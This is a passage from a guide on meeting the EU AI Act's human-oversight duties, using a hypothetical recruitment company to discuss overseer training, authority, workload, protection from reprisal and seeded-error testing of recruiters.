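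An organisation that buys a doubtful system, warns its staff about automation bias and treats that as oversight will find Green's objection hard to answer. The objection has less force against an organisation that checks whether its staff decide better with the system than without it, and stops using the system if they don't. Green wants public agencies to justify their systems in much the same way, and a private company can collect some of the evidence during training.

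### The example company's training plan

The company trains its recruiters shortly before the vendor's rebuilt scoring model goes live in early 2028. Agency recruiters take the same training in late August, before they see any scores in September. The lead overseer and her deputy take all of the recruiters' training, plus two sessions of their own.

| Session | Who | What they do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
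| Purpose and known failures | Everyone | Discuss the vendor's test results and five real mistakes | 1 hour |
| Reading scores | Everyone | Choose between applicants with similar scores and give reasons | 1 hour |
| Practice with feedback | Everyone | Judge 40 applications, 10 of which have wrong scores | 4 hours |
| Overriding | Everyone | Change scores and withdraw rejections in a test copy | 30 minutes |
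| Stopping and reporting | Lead and deputy | Stop the test copy, find every waiting application and rehearse the calls | 2 hours |
| Monthly patterns | Lead and deputy | Look for unusual gaps in six months of figures | 4 hours |
| Refresher | Everyone | Judge 20 new applications, 5 of which have wrong scores | 2 hours |

Recruiters take the refresher every six months and whenever the vendor changes the model. After a model change, they complete it before using the new scores.

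The 40 practice applications come mostly from the company's own files, with names and contact details removed, once its data protection officer has confirmed that it may reuse them. Some of the wrong scores result from plain mistakes, such as a misread date. Others involve a CV in Polish, a gap for parental leave, or an applicant who copied the job advert into her CV and scored 95. Where the right answer is a matter of judgement, the company uses an application only if two senior recruiters independently reached the same decision.

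In the set of applications used to train recruiters, one of the first three has a wrong score. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on AI advice at the start and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. The trainer tells recruiters that the set contains more mistakes than they will meet in ordinary work, so that they don't leave distrusting everything.

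For each application, the recruiter writes down her decision before she sees the score. She then keeps or changes it, and the trainer shows her the agreed answer and the reason for it. Each application takes five minutes plus one minute for feedback, so the 40 applications take four hours.

The company counts both the wrong scores a recruiter catches and the sound scores she rejects, because a recruiter who rejected every score would catch all ten mistakes but also reject 30 sound scores. In the second half of the set, the company wants her to catch at least four of the five wrong scores and reject no more than three of the 15 sound ones. This target is only a rough guide, because someone who usually catches six wrong scores in ten would still catch at least four of five about one time in three. Recruiters who miss the target practise on another 20 applications. Everyone then takes the tests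 in the competence profile, using applications they have not seen before.

The written first decisions also help the company answer Green. They show how often seeing the score led a recruiter to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a good decision. The practice set exaggerates the harm because it contains so many wrong scores, so the company has to adjust for the rate of wrong scores it finds in ordinary work. If the scores mislead recruiters more often than they help even after that adjustment, the company should stop showing them.

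If only one recruiter still has this problem after the extra practice, the company gives her the applications without their scores. She will take longer over some of them, but she can still do the job she did before the company bought the tool.

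## Giving overseers authority, time and support

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority and "the necessary support" as well as competence and training. Without authority and support, a recruiter who has passed every test in the competence profile might recognise a wrong score but leave it unchanged, because her manager has to approve each change or she has 40 more applications to read before five o'clock. The Act does not define "authority" or "necessary support".

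### What authority means in practice

At its simplest, authority is the formal power to change a score or decide against it, without which the overseer can only watch. Both the company's rules and the software must allow her to do this, as Article 14(4)(d) and (e) require.

A recruiter may also need her manager's consent to use some of her powers. Suppose she can change a score only after her manager signs a form, and the tool sends out rejections every evening. If the manager takes two days to sign, the applicant receives the rejection before the recruiter can change the score. The manager holds the real authority in such a company, and so is the one who needs the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.

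Some decisions justify a superior's involvement. Stopping the tool for a week affects every vacancy, so a director may reasonably want a say in how long the stop lasts. But the lead overseer should be able to stop the tool first and explain afterwards, because the tool may wrongly reject more applicants during each hour of discussion.

Authority also depends on what happens to someone who uses it. If a recruiter's bonus depends on how many applications she closes, she loses money whenever she stops to check a score, even if nobody has forbidden it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers who "have" the necessary authority, which arguably means more than permission, since few people will use a power if they may lose their job for it. A deployer could argue that permission is enough because the article doesn't mention penalties. The wider reading better fits the Act's aim of effective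 oversight, although no court has ruled on it.

### What data protection law contributes

EU data protection law dealt with the same problem earlier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The recitals give online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

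A company can avoid this restriction by having a person make the decision, so it has a reason to involve someone just for show. The EU's national data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their February 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must be carried out by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". That person should also consider all the relevant data. Article 26(2) of the AI Act uses similar wording, though its drafters may not have borrowed it from the guidelines.

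Dutch courts applied Article 22 in two cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court found that Ola had deducted money from a driver's earnings with no human intervention. The same court accepted Uber's explanation that its staff had investigated drivers for fraud before ending their accounts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its staff had more than a symbolic part in the decisions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

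The Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans, and it argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The score therefore falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. The example company's situation differs somewhat, because its recruitment tool scores applications for the company itself, while SCHUFA supplied scores to other businesses. The company would still be unwise to rely on that difference if its recruiters almost always follow the scores.

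Much of this also applies to Article 26(2). To have authority, an overseer must be able to change the result. What she does in practice matters more than her title, and the organisation should be able to show what she did.

The consequences differ, however. Under the GDPR, a decision may count as solely automated if its reviewer lacks authority, and the company then needs a legal ground to make it. Under the AI Act, the company breaches Article 26(2) by assigning oversight to someone without authority, whether or not any decision counts as solely automated. Article 26(2) also covers power over the system, such as stopping it, while the guidelines concern individual decisions. Complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. For example, a company could meet Article 26(2) by choosing an excellent overseer but still breach the GDPR if that person never sees most of the rejections.

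The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has written more practical guidance on this. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff, and cited Article 14 of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*, the draft had four chapters, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. Only one is about the reviewer, and this breadth is useful because a company can undermine her work through any of the other three areas.

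The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that this version requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs. If the example tool ignores cover letters, a recruiter must be free to rely on a letter that explains a two-year gap. A company rule that lets her correct only factual errors in the score would deny her that freedom. The guidance interprets the GDPR and does not bind anyone under Article 26(2), but it covers reviews of online job applications, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) gives as an example.

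### Protection from dismissal

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 contains the closest parallel to the AI Act's Article 26(2). The Directive covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies, which organise people's work through an app or website. Article 10(2) requires the people who oversee a platform's automated systems to have the necessary "competence, training and authority", including authority for "overriding automated decisions". Platforms must also ensure "sufficient human resources" for oversight.

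The directive protects overseers from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. For example, a platform may not discipline an employee for reversing the suspension of 30 couriers, even if her manager thinks she was too generous. Only a human may make the initial decision to suspend or end a worker's account.

If a platform dismisses an overseer, she may have to prove why, unless national law makes that easier. When a platform ends a courier's contract after the courier has used a right under the directive, Article 23 can require the platform to prove that it had another reason. But that rule covers people who perform platform work, which an overseer in the platform's office usually does not. Platforms do have a financial reason to comply, since breaches of Article 10 can lead to fines up to the GDPR's highest limit.

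| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 26(2) | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Oversight of high-risk AI systems | Oversight of automated systems at labour platforms |
| Authority | To change the decision, according to the guidelines | "Necessary" authority, undefined | Includes overriding automated decisions |
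| Resources | Not specified | "Necessary support" | "Sufficient human resources" |
| Protection for overseers | None | None | From dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |

A directive generally binds private companies only once a member state has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and all but four states missed it, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three states that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The fourth state to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with Italy, Slovakia and Estonia in the keywords of Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre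 az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged states to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Until Germany does, an overseer at a private German platform will probably have to rely on ordinary employment law.

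The AI Act contains no such protection, and the directive does not help the example company's recruiters because the company is not a platform. A deployer could also cite the directive against a broad reading of Article 26(2). Lawmakers adopted both laws in 2024 but wrote protection from dismissal only into the directive, which suggests that they did not mean the AI Act to include it. This is a good argument against a new employment right for overseers, but a weaker defence for a company that punishes recruiters for overriding scores, because the company must still show that those recruiters have the necessary authority.

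Other laws give overseers limited protection. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so a recruiter who reports an unlawful use of the tool has some protection. Those rules don't cover a recruiter who overrides 20 scores in a week, because she has not reported a breach. National law may protect her against unfair dismissal, but it is less likely to help if her employer gives her worse shifts or does not renew her temporary contract.

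Temporary staff have the most to fear from overriding a system. In her opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) writes that senior employees whom companies let go now work as contractors supervising the software that replaced them, though she offers little evidence of how common this is. A company that dislikes a contractor's overrides can choose not to renew the contract. The example company's agency recruiters are in a similar position, because they hope the company will ask for them again next September.

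### Why overseers leave mistakes alone

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). One is that human operators have the authority to decide. Operators may be reluctant to overrule a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles complex data.

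The fear is reasonable. When a recruiter invites a low-scoring applicant who interviews badly, her colleagues see both the result and the score that predicted it, but nobody finds out when she accepts a low score and rejects someone excellent. A recruiter who wants to avoid trouble will therefore follow the tool.

Managers can take away a power that national rules grant, as happened in the Polish employment service. Between 2014 and 2019 the service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

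Performance targets can discourage overseers from checking a system's output even when no rule forbids it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with welfare claims and sent people debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number sent, and many processed them without proper review.

The EDPS recommends that overseers have stable contracts, fair pay, healthy working hours and enough time for each decision. The time needed depends on the judgement involved. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence. The EDPS also recommends that employers treat oversight as a real safeguard and that overseers be able to override the system without fearing open or hidden consequences.

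The EDPS also warns employers against using overseers as scapegoats. After a failure, they should look for the causes in the design, procedures and workload as well as in one person's conduct. Suppose the example tool wrongly rejects a qualified nurse and a recruiter misses the mistake. The company could reprimand the recruiter, or it could ask why she had 140 applications to read that day. Only the second response makes the next mistake less likely. (The EDPS states that the paper is not a legal interpretation, so its measures are good practice and not a test of compliance with Article 26(2).)

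But authority alone does not produce fair decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an online experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 other people acting as applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out both.

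The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic AI. They told those with AI advice which kind they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed.

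Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices to the same extent in every group.

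Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, far less often than people followed biased advice in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Most participants would have earned more if they had followed the AI's advice completely. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and the AI's bias still affected the results.

These professionals had more authority than most overseers will have. They could reject any recommendation without asking anyone, and no manager would punish them for it. The experiment therefore cannot show how fear of punishment affects overseers, but it shows that removing the obstacles to overriding is not enough. Overseers also need to know which reasons justify an override, and the payment rule did not reward participants for being fair.

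The evidence on company norms comes from interviews and workshops that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 volunteers from the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", but 13 people who chose to take part are weak evidence for such a general claim.

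If the finding holds more widely, employers can use it by issuing a guideline that tells people to question scores. People who follow company guidelines even when they disagree with them will probably follow this one too.

### Time, information and backup

An overseer can hardly work without time, information and someone to turn to, so "necessary support" should include all three.

Suppose the example company sets aside 60 hours of its recruiters' time each month to review 1,200 applications, or three minutes per application. In training, a recruiter needed five minutes to read an application and reach her own decision. She must also check what the tool extracted from the CV, compare her decision with the score and write down a reason, which brings the total to about ten minutes. At that rate the company needs 200 hours a month, 140 more than it has set aside. To cover the shortfall, it would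 need another full-time recruiter reviewing applications seven hours a day, 20 days a month.

In September, when applications double, the company needs 400 hours. If it still provides only 60, each application gets 90 seconds.

The company could add staff, read a random sample or read only the applications that trigger an alert. To compare these options, suppose that 120 of the month's 1,200 scores are wrong and that a recruiter recognises every wrong score when she has ten minutes for each application. Suppose also that 300 applications trigger alerts, such as those in an untested language or with dates the tool could not read, and that 70 of these have wrong scores. Reading all 300 takes 50 hours, which leaves ten hours for a random sample of 60 others.

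| Approach | Hours a month | Applications read properly | Wrong scores found |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 200 | 1,200 | 120 |
| Random sample | 60 | 360 | 36 |
| Alerts and a small random sample | 60 | 360 | About 73 |

Alerts find twice as many wrong scores as a random sample in the same time, but only because someone knew what to look for. They would miss a fault that nobody had expected. The small random sample is meant to reveal such faults, but it will do so slowly because it contains only about three wrong scores.

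The EDPS accepts that organisations that make very many decisions may need to review only a sample, but it points out that this review usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. People whose cases are not sampled may never learn of a mistake. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, closer checks where the risk is higher or the system's confidence is lower, and a way to use the results to change the system.

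If the example company rejects 840 applicants because of their scores and nobody has properly read their applications, it has made hundreds of solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. The vendor's instructions may also require a recruiter to read every application scored below 40 before the company rejects the applicant. Because the scores are a ranking, that would mean reading 480 applications. At ten minutes each, this would take 80 hours, so a budget of 60 hours would breach Article 26(1).

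The company therefore decides to read all 1,200 applications and hires another recruiter. The lead overseer uses random samples and alerts for her monthly review, where they work well because she is looking for patterns rather than deciding cases. Each application takes ten minutes, twice as long as reading alone would, so on these figures the tool slows the company down and is worth keeping only if it improves the recruiters' decisions.

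Giving recruiters enough total hours is not sufficient, because a recruiter can run out of attention before she runs out of time. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The example company limits each recruiter to 30 applications a day, or five hours of reading. Two recruiters can then handle an ordinary day's 60 applications, and four can handle a day in September.

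Overseers also need information that they can't find for themselves. The company shows recruiters the whole application and what the tool read from it, and sends them a short notice of every change to the scoring model. It also tells them what happened to applicants they invited against the score. The volunteers in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they rarely learned whether they or the AI had been right. The company can tell recruiters this about the people it interviews, but not about those it rejects.

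An overseer needs backup from a technician who answers when the tool behaves strangely, a lawyer who can advise on possible discrimination and a colleague who can give a second opinion. The EDPS checklist also calls for a documented way to settle disagreements between two overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. In the example, a second recruiter reads the application without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. If they still disagree, the applicant gets an interview, because an hour spent on an unnecessary interview does less harm than a wrongful rejection, which may deprive someone of a job.

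Better support for overseers cannot make up for a poor system. The EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A company whose recruiters have to correct a third of a tool's scores should return the tool to the vendor instead of hiring more recruiters.

### A written mandate

Under the checklist, organisations should state the power to override in the overseer's task description. They should also grant "stop-the-line" authority "without risk of reprisal". The term comes from factories where any worker may halt production. A short mandate can cover both powers. In the example company, the managing director signs the mandate, because a promise from the head of recruitment would not bind the finance department when it sets targets.

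1. **Scores.** An overseer may disregard or change any score, and may invite or reject an applicant against it, without anyone's approval.
2. **Rejections.** She may hold back any rejection until she has read the application, and may withdraw one that the tool has already sent.
3. **Reasons.** She writes one or two sentences about the job and the applicant for every decision, whether or not she agrees with the score.
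4. **Stopping the tool.** The lead overseer or her deputy may stop the tool at once and informs the managing director the same day. Any other overseer may ask for a stop, and the lead must answer within an hour.
5. **Restarting it.** The managing director may restart the tool only after reading the lead overseer's written opinion, and gives written reasons if they disagree.
6. **Time.** An overseer reads no more than 30 applications a day. If more arrive, they wait or the company brings in more trained people. Nobody rejects an applicant on the score alone.
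7. **Disagreement.** A manager may reverse an overseer's decision only after reading the whole application, and records the reversal under her own name.
8. **Protection.** The company does not hold an override, a delay or a stop made in good faith against anyone in appraisals, pay, shifts or renewals, even if the score proves right.
9. **Limits.** An overseer may not decide on grounds such as sex, nationality or age, or decide the case of someone she knows.

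The company asks for reasons in every case because requiring them only for overrides would make it easier to agree with the tool. It limits the protection because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment used their freedom partly to follow their own preferences. The protection doesn't cover discrimination, and the company can still retrain a recruiter or move her to other work if she repeatedly misjudges applications. It should base that decision on the quality of her judgements, not on how often she overrides scores.

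The mandate cannot fully protect the agency recruiters, because the agency is their employer. The company therefore puts the same promise into its contract with the agency and lets the lead overseer, who has no hiring targets, decide which agency recruiters to invite back. National employment law determines whether any recruiter could enforce the promise in court. The company could make the promise firmer by writing it into employment contracts or agreeing it with staff representatives.

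### Signs that authority exists only on paper

An internal auditor who wanted to know whether the company follows its mandate could look for these signs:

- Accepting a score takes one click, but changing it takes a form, a signature or a call to the vendor.
- The daily target leaves three minutes for an application that needs ten.
- Managers reverse overrides without opening the application.
- Recruiters can't name the person who may stop the tool, or that person has no login for it.
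- The company stops the tool only when the vendor recommends it.
- Recruiters ask colleagues whether they are "allowed" to disagree with a score.
- After a mistake, the company questions the recruiter but not her workload or the tool.
- Recruiters who often disagree with the tool get fewer shifts, or the agency stops sending them.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A company may never have stopped its tool because the tool has worked well, and a manager may have reversed one override in a hurry. The daily target is harder to explain away, since dividing the hours by the number of applications shows how much time recruiters have for each one. The auditor should also talk to recruiters without their managers present, because the Polish managers' ban on overrides would not have appeared in the national rules.

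## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A recruiter with a signed mandate and ten minutes for each application may still miss most of the wrong scores. Article 26(2) does not expressly require the example company to measure how many she catches, and the tests in the competence profile do not show how she handles the thirtieth application of an ordinary day.

### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes, checklist audits and observation of overseers at work. Their sample checklist items, based on Article 14, cover whether the overseer has been made aware that she may overtrust AI, whether her training enables her to understand the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. In the observational approach, researchers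 watch overseers for a set time and record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

A checklist takes few resources, and auditors already know how to use one. But an auditor could tick all three sample items for a recruiter who never catches a wrong score. People could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as ones on the overseer's skills or the length of her shift.

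Experiments measure whether overseers catch errors, which anyone relying on the checklist has to assume. But running them takes people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also say it is unclear how often a company would have to repeat the experiments, for example after a system update or a change of staff.

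They suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear but wrong result. It would be better to use the checklist for failures that need no experiment, such as a missing stop button, and to test whatever a checklist cannot establish. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

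Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did, in hindsight, as the best possible option. Such a defence is harder if the company set its pass mark before testing its overseers.

### Proving automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias, not to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer, which also controls many of its causes, such as workload. They think it plausible that deployers share the duty to the extent that they control those causes, because "necessary" competence and training in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14.

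Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone is not enough, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and nobody can call a measure effective without checking its results. On their reading, proof that overseers relied too much on a system could be evidence of a breach.

It is hard to prove that an overseer is biased toward accepting an AI system's output. A recruiter who accepts one wrong score may simply have misread the CV, so proof requires evidence from many decisions. Re-enacting a company's process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, for example by looking for decisions made too quickly.

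Testing an overseer for bias towards a tool also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which the vendor of a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The company invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is below the vendor's threshold, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The company might reasonably judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds. If nobody can say whether the selection was fair, it is hard to show that the recruiter who accepted it was biased towards the tool.

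They mainly propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with findings on automation bias and other biases, including the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. They describe empirically testing every oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it. A less demanding alternative is a checklist of causes of bias and remedies that psychologists have verified.

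Langer and colleagues cite this work to support their call for standards that adapt to new research, and the draft European standard on oversight has a heading on testing for automation bias. A standard that refers to the state of research would stay current, but a ten-person firm would have to work out what to do from studies that disagree. The verified checklist would therefore probably help small deployers more.

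A company can avoid much of the difficulty of proof by deliberately inserting wrong outputs, called seeded errors, for which it already knows the correct answers. This takes some work, and the company already has a figure that seems to serve the same purpose.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of outputs that an overseer changes, and software can record it automatically. Suppose that over two months, two recruiters each review 1,200 scores, 60 of which are wrong.

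| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores caught | 24 of 60 (40%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Correct scores overturned | 23 of 1,140 (2.0%) | 46 of 1,140 (4.0%) |
| All overrides | 47 | 47 |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Mistakes remaining | 59 | 105 |

The two look identical on the company's dashboard, although A catches 24 times as many wrong scores. In general:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

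Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches (the detection rate), and f is the share of correct outputs she overturns (the false override rate). The formula gives 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02 for A and 0.05 × 0.017 + 0.95 × 0.04 for B, both about 0.039.

Even if the company knows that 5% of the scores are wrong, an override rate of 3.9% means the recruiters could be catching anywhere from none to 78% of the errors. Usually the company does not know the error rate. If overrides rise in March, the tool may have become worse, or the recruiters may have become more alert or merely more suspicious.

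The last row of the table is uncomfortable even for A. If the company had followed every score, it would have made 60 mistakes. A misses 36 wrong scores and overturns 23 correct ones, so 59 mistakes remain. An overseer reduces the number of mistakes only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. When 5% of scores are wrong, her detection rate must therefore be more than 19 times her false override rate. (This counts all mistakes equally. A company that considers a wrongful rejection worse than an unnecessary interview should weight them differently.)

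*EduPanel* (2026) shows that changes to an overseer's decisions can reveal little about whether she notices errors. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17% of cases) as when it was wrong (21%). However, they also stated how far they agreed with each output, and they caught 44% of the planted errors this way, with false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. The experts often recognised a problem without acting on it, so a company should record an overseer's opinion of each output as well as her decision.

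False overrides are fairly easy to count because every override leaves a record. A second recruiter could reread A's 47 overrides, without seeing the scores or A's decisions, in about eight hours. Missed errors are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 1,153 scores A accepted. Seeding 30 errors is much quicker than collecting 30 wrong scores from ordinary work, which would mean rereading about 600 applications and take 100 hours.

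### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Screeners check X-ray images of baggage for weapons and bombs but almost never see a real one, so they get little feedback. People also detect fewer targets when targets are rare. Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag or shows a stored image of a bag that contains one.

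Under the consolidated EU rules (EUR-Lex, 2023), the machine must not indicate that an image is a test until the screener has responded or failed to respond. It must then show her a message with the result. The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months. Every six months someone must evaluate her performance, give her the results and use them to plan her training. Projecting test images is one of two permitted forms of recurrent training for X-ray operators. The other is at least six hours of classroom or computer-based training and testing every six months.

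These operators must also be certified and renew their certification at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened the procedure from 1 January 2026. Initial certification now consists of a theory test or interview, a practical test and a standardised test on images of varying difficulty. For renewal, an evaluation of the screener's ordinary work can replace the practical test. A training institute that certifies screeners for the national authority must be independent of their employers and instructors, although the authority may let an approved instructor run the practical test. A screener who does not renew in time, normally within three months, may no longer do the job. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), which the Commission adopted in February 2026 to amend the aviation rules, left these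 requirements unchanged.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threats, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

Some of those catches may have been too easy, since a screener who spots a projected image because it looks fake has not shown that she would find a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. Based on their ratings, adjusted for the mix of images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such flaws, so they may have noticed more of them than they would at work.

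Screeners can also learn a fixed set of images. The UK Civil Aviation Authority requires changes to 10% of the images in an approved library before the library can be approved again (*Threat image projection*).

The company can copy much of this method, but 88% is no guide to what its recruiters should achieve. The right score for an application is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a bag contains a gun. The AI Act also does not create an authority that certifies recruiters.

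### A seeded-error test for recruiters

The company tests each recruiter over three months, or 60 working days. The lead overseer first chooses 30 errors based on the tool's past failures, which she finds in her monthly reviews, confirmed overrides, complaints and notices from the vendor. She includes scores that are too high and too low, and errors of different sizes. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but 29% of the smallest. They also caught 51% of false positives but 40% of false negatives, which in recruitment are good applicants with low scores.

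*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but consequential errors when they used the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries between them. A misread date in a CV would be an error of this kind.

The lead overseer puts each error into an invented application, which she can adapt from past applications if she changes everything that could identify the applicant. Two senior recruiters then decide separately, without seeing the score, whether to invite the applicant. If they disagree, the company drops the case. The lead overseer also prepares 30 invented applications with sound scores, so that a recruiter who recognises an application as invented can't infer that its score is wrong.

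The software places the 60 test cases in the recruiter's ordinary queue at random, so she sees one a day on average but cannot relax after the first. She knows the company uses test cases and why, but only the lead overseer and one technician know which cases are tests. If 5% of the real scores are wrong, the seeded errors raise the share of wrong scores she sees to only 6.5%. The share in the training set was 25%, which probably made errors easier to catch.

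The company never changes a real applicant's score for the test, because that person could lose an interview if the recruiter missed the error. An invented applicant could also harm real ones by taking an interview place or pushing them down the ranking. The lead overseer therefore sets the test scores by hand and keeps them out of the ranking and the monthly figures. The software blocks all messages to invented applicants. As soon as the recruiter submits her decision, the software shows her that the case was a test and what the agreed answer was.

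The company does not follow AESIA's advice to keep forced errors in a test environment, because missing an error in an invented application cannot get a real applicant rejected. If the vendor cannot guarantee that invented applications will stay separate from real ones, the company should use a test copy of the tool, even though the results will reveal less about ordinary work.

The recruiter catches an error if she identifies the score as wrong and makes the agreed decision. The company records separately the cases in which she notices a problem but follows the score anyway. One recruiter's results might look like this:

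| Seeded error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misread date or job title | 10 | 10 |
| Low score for a CV in an untested language | 6 | 5 |
| Low score because of parental leave | 5 | 1 |
| High score for a CV that copies the job advert | 5 | 5 |
| Low score because the tool ignored the cover letter | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 24 |

The overseer's total looks good, but four of her six misses involve parental leave. She caught only one of the five parental leave cases. Five cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but this result is reason enough to train her again on discrimination.

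Gaube and colleagues link successful error detection to whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether the available interventions work. These conditions help work out why someone missed a seeded error. If all the recruiters miss the same one, the company should check whether the screen makes the error detectable before giving them more training.

The company repeats the test with new cases every year and after each change to the scoring model. Preparing a set takes 20 hours at 20 minutes per case, and each recruiter spends ten hours reading it. The company has to allow this time in addition to the time for real applications.

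### What pass mark the company could defend

The recruiter caught 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80%, but with so few cases her true detection rate could be quite different. A standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% Wilson score interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

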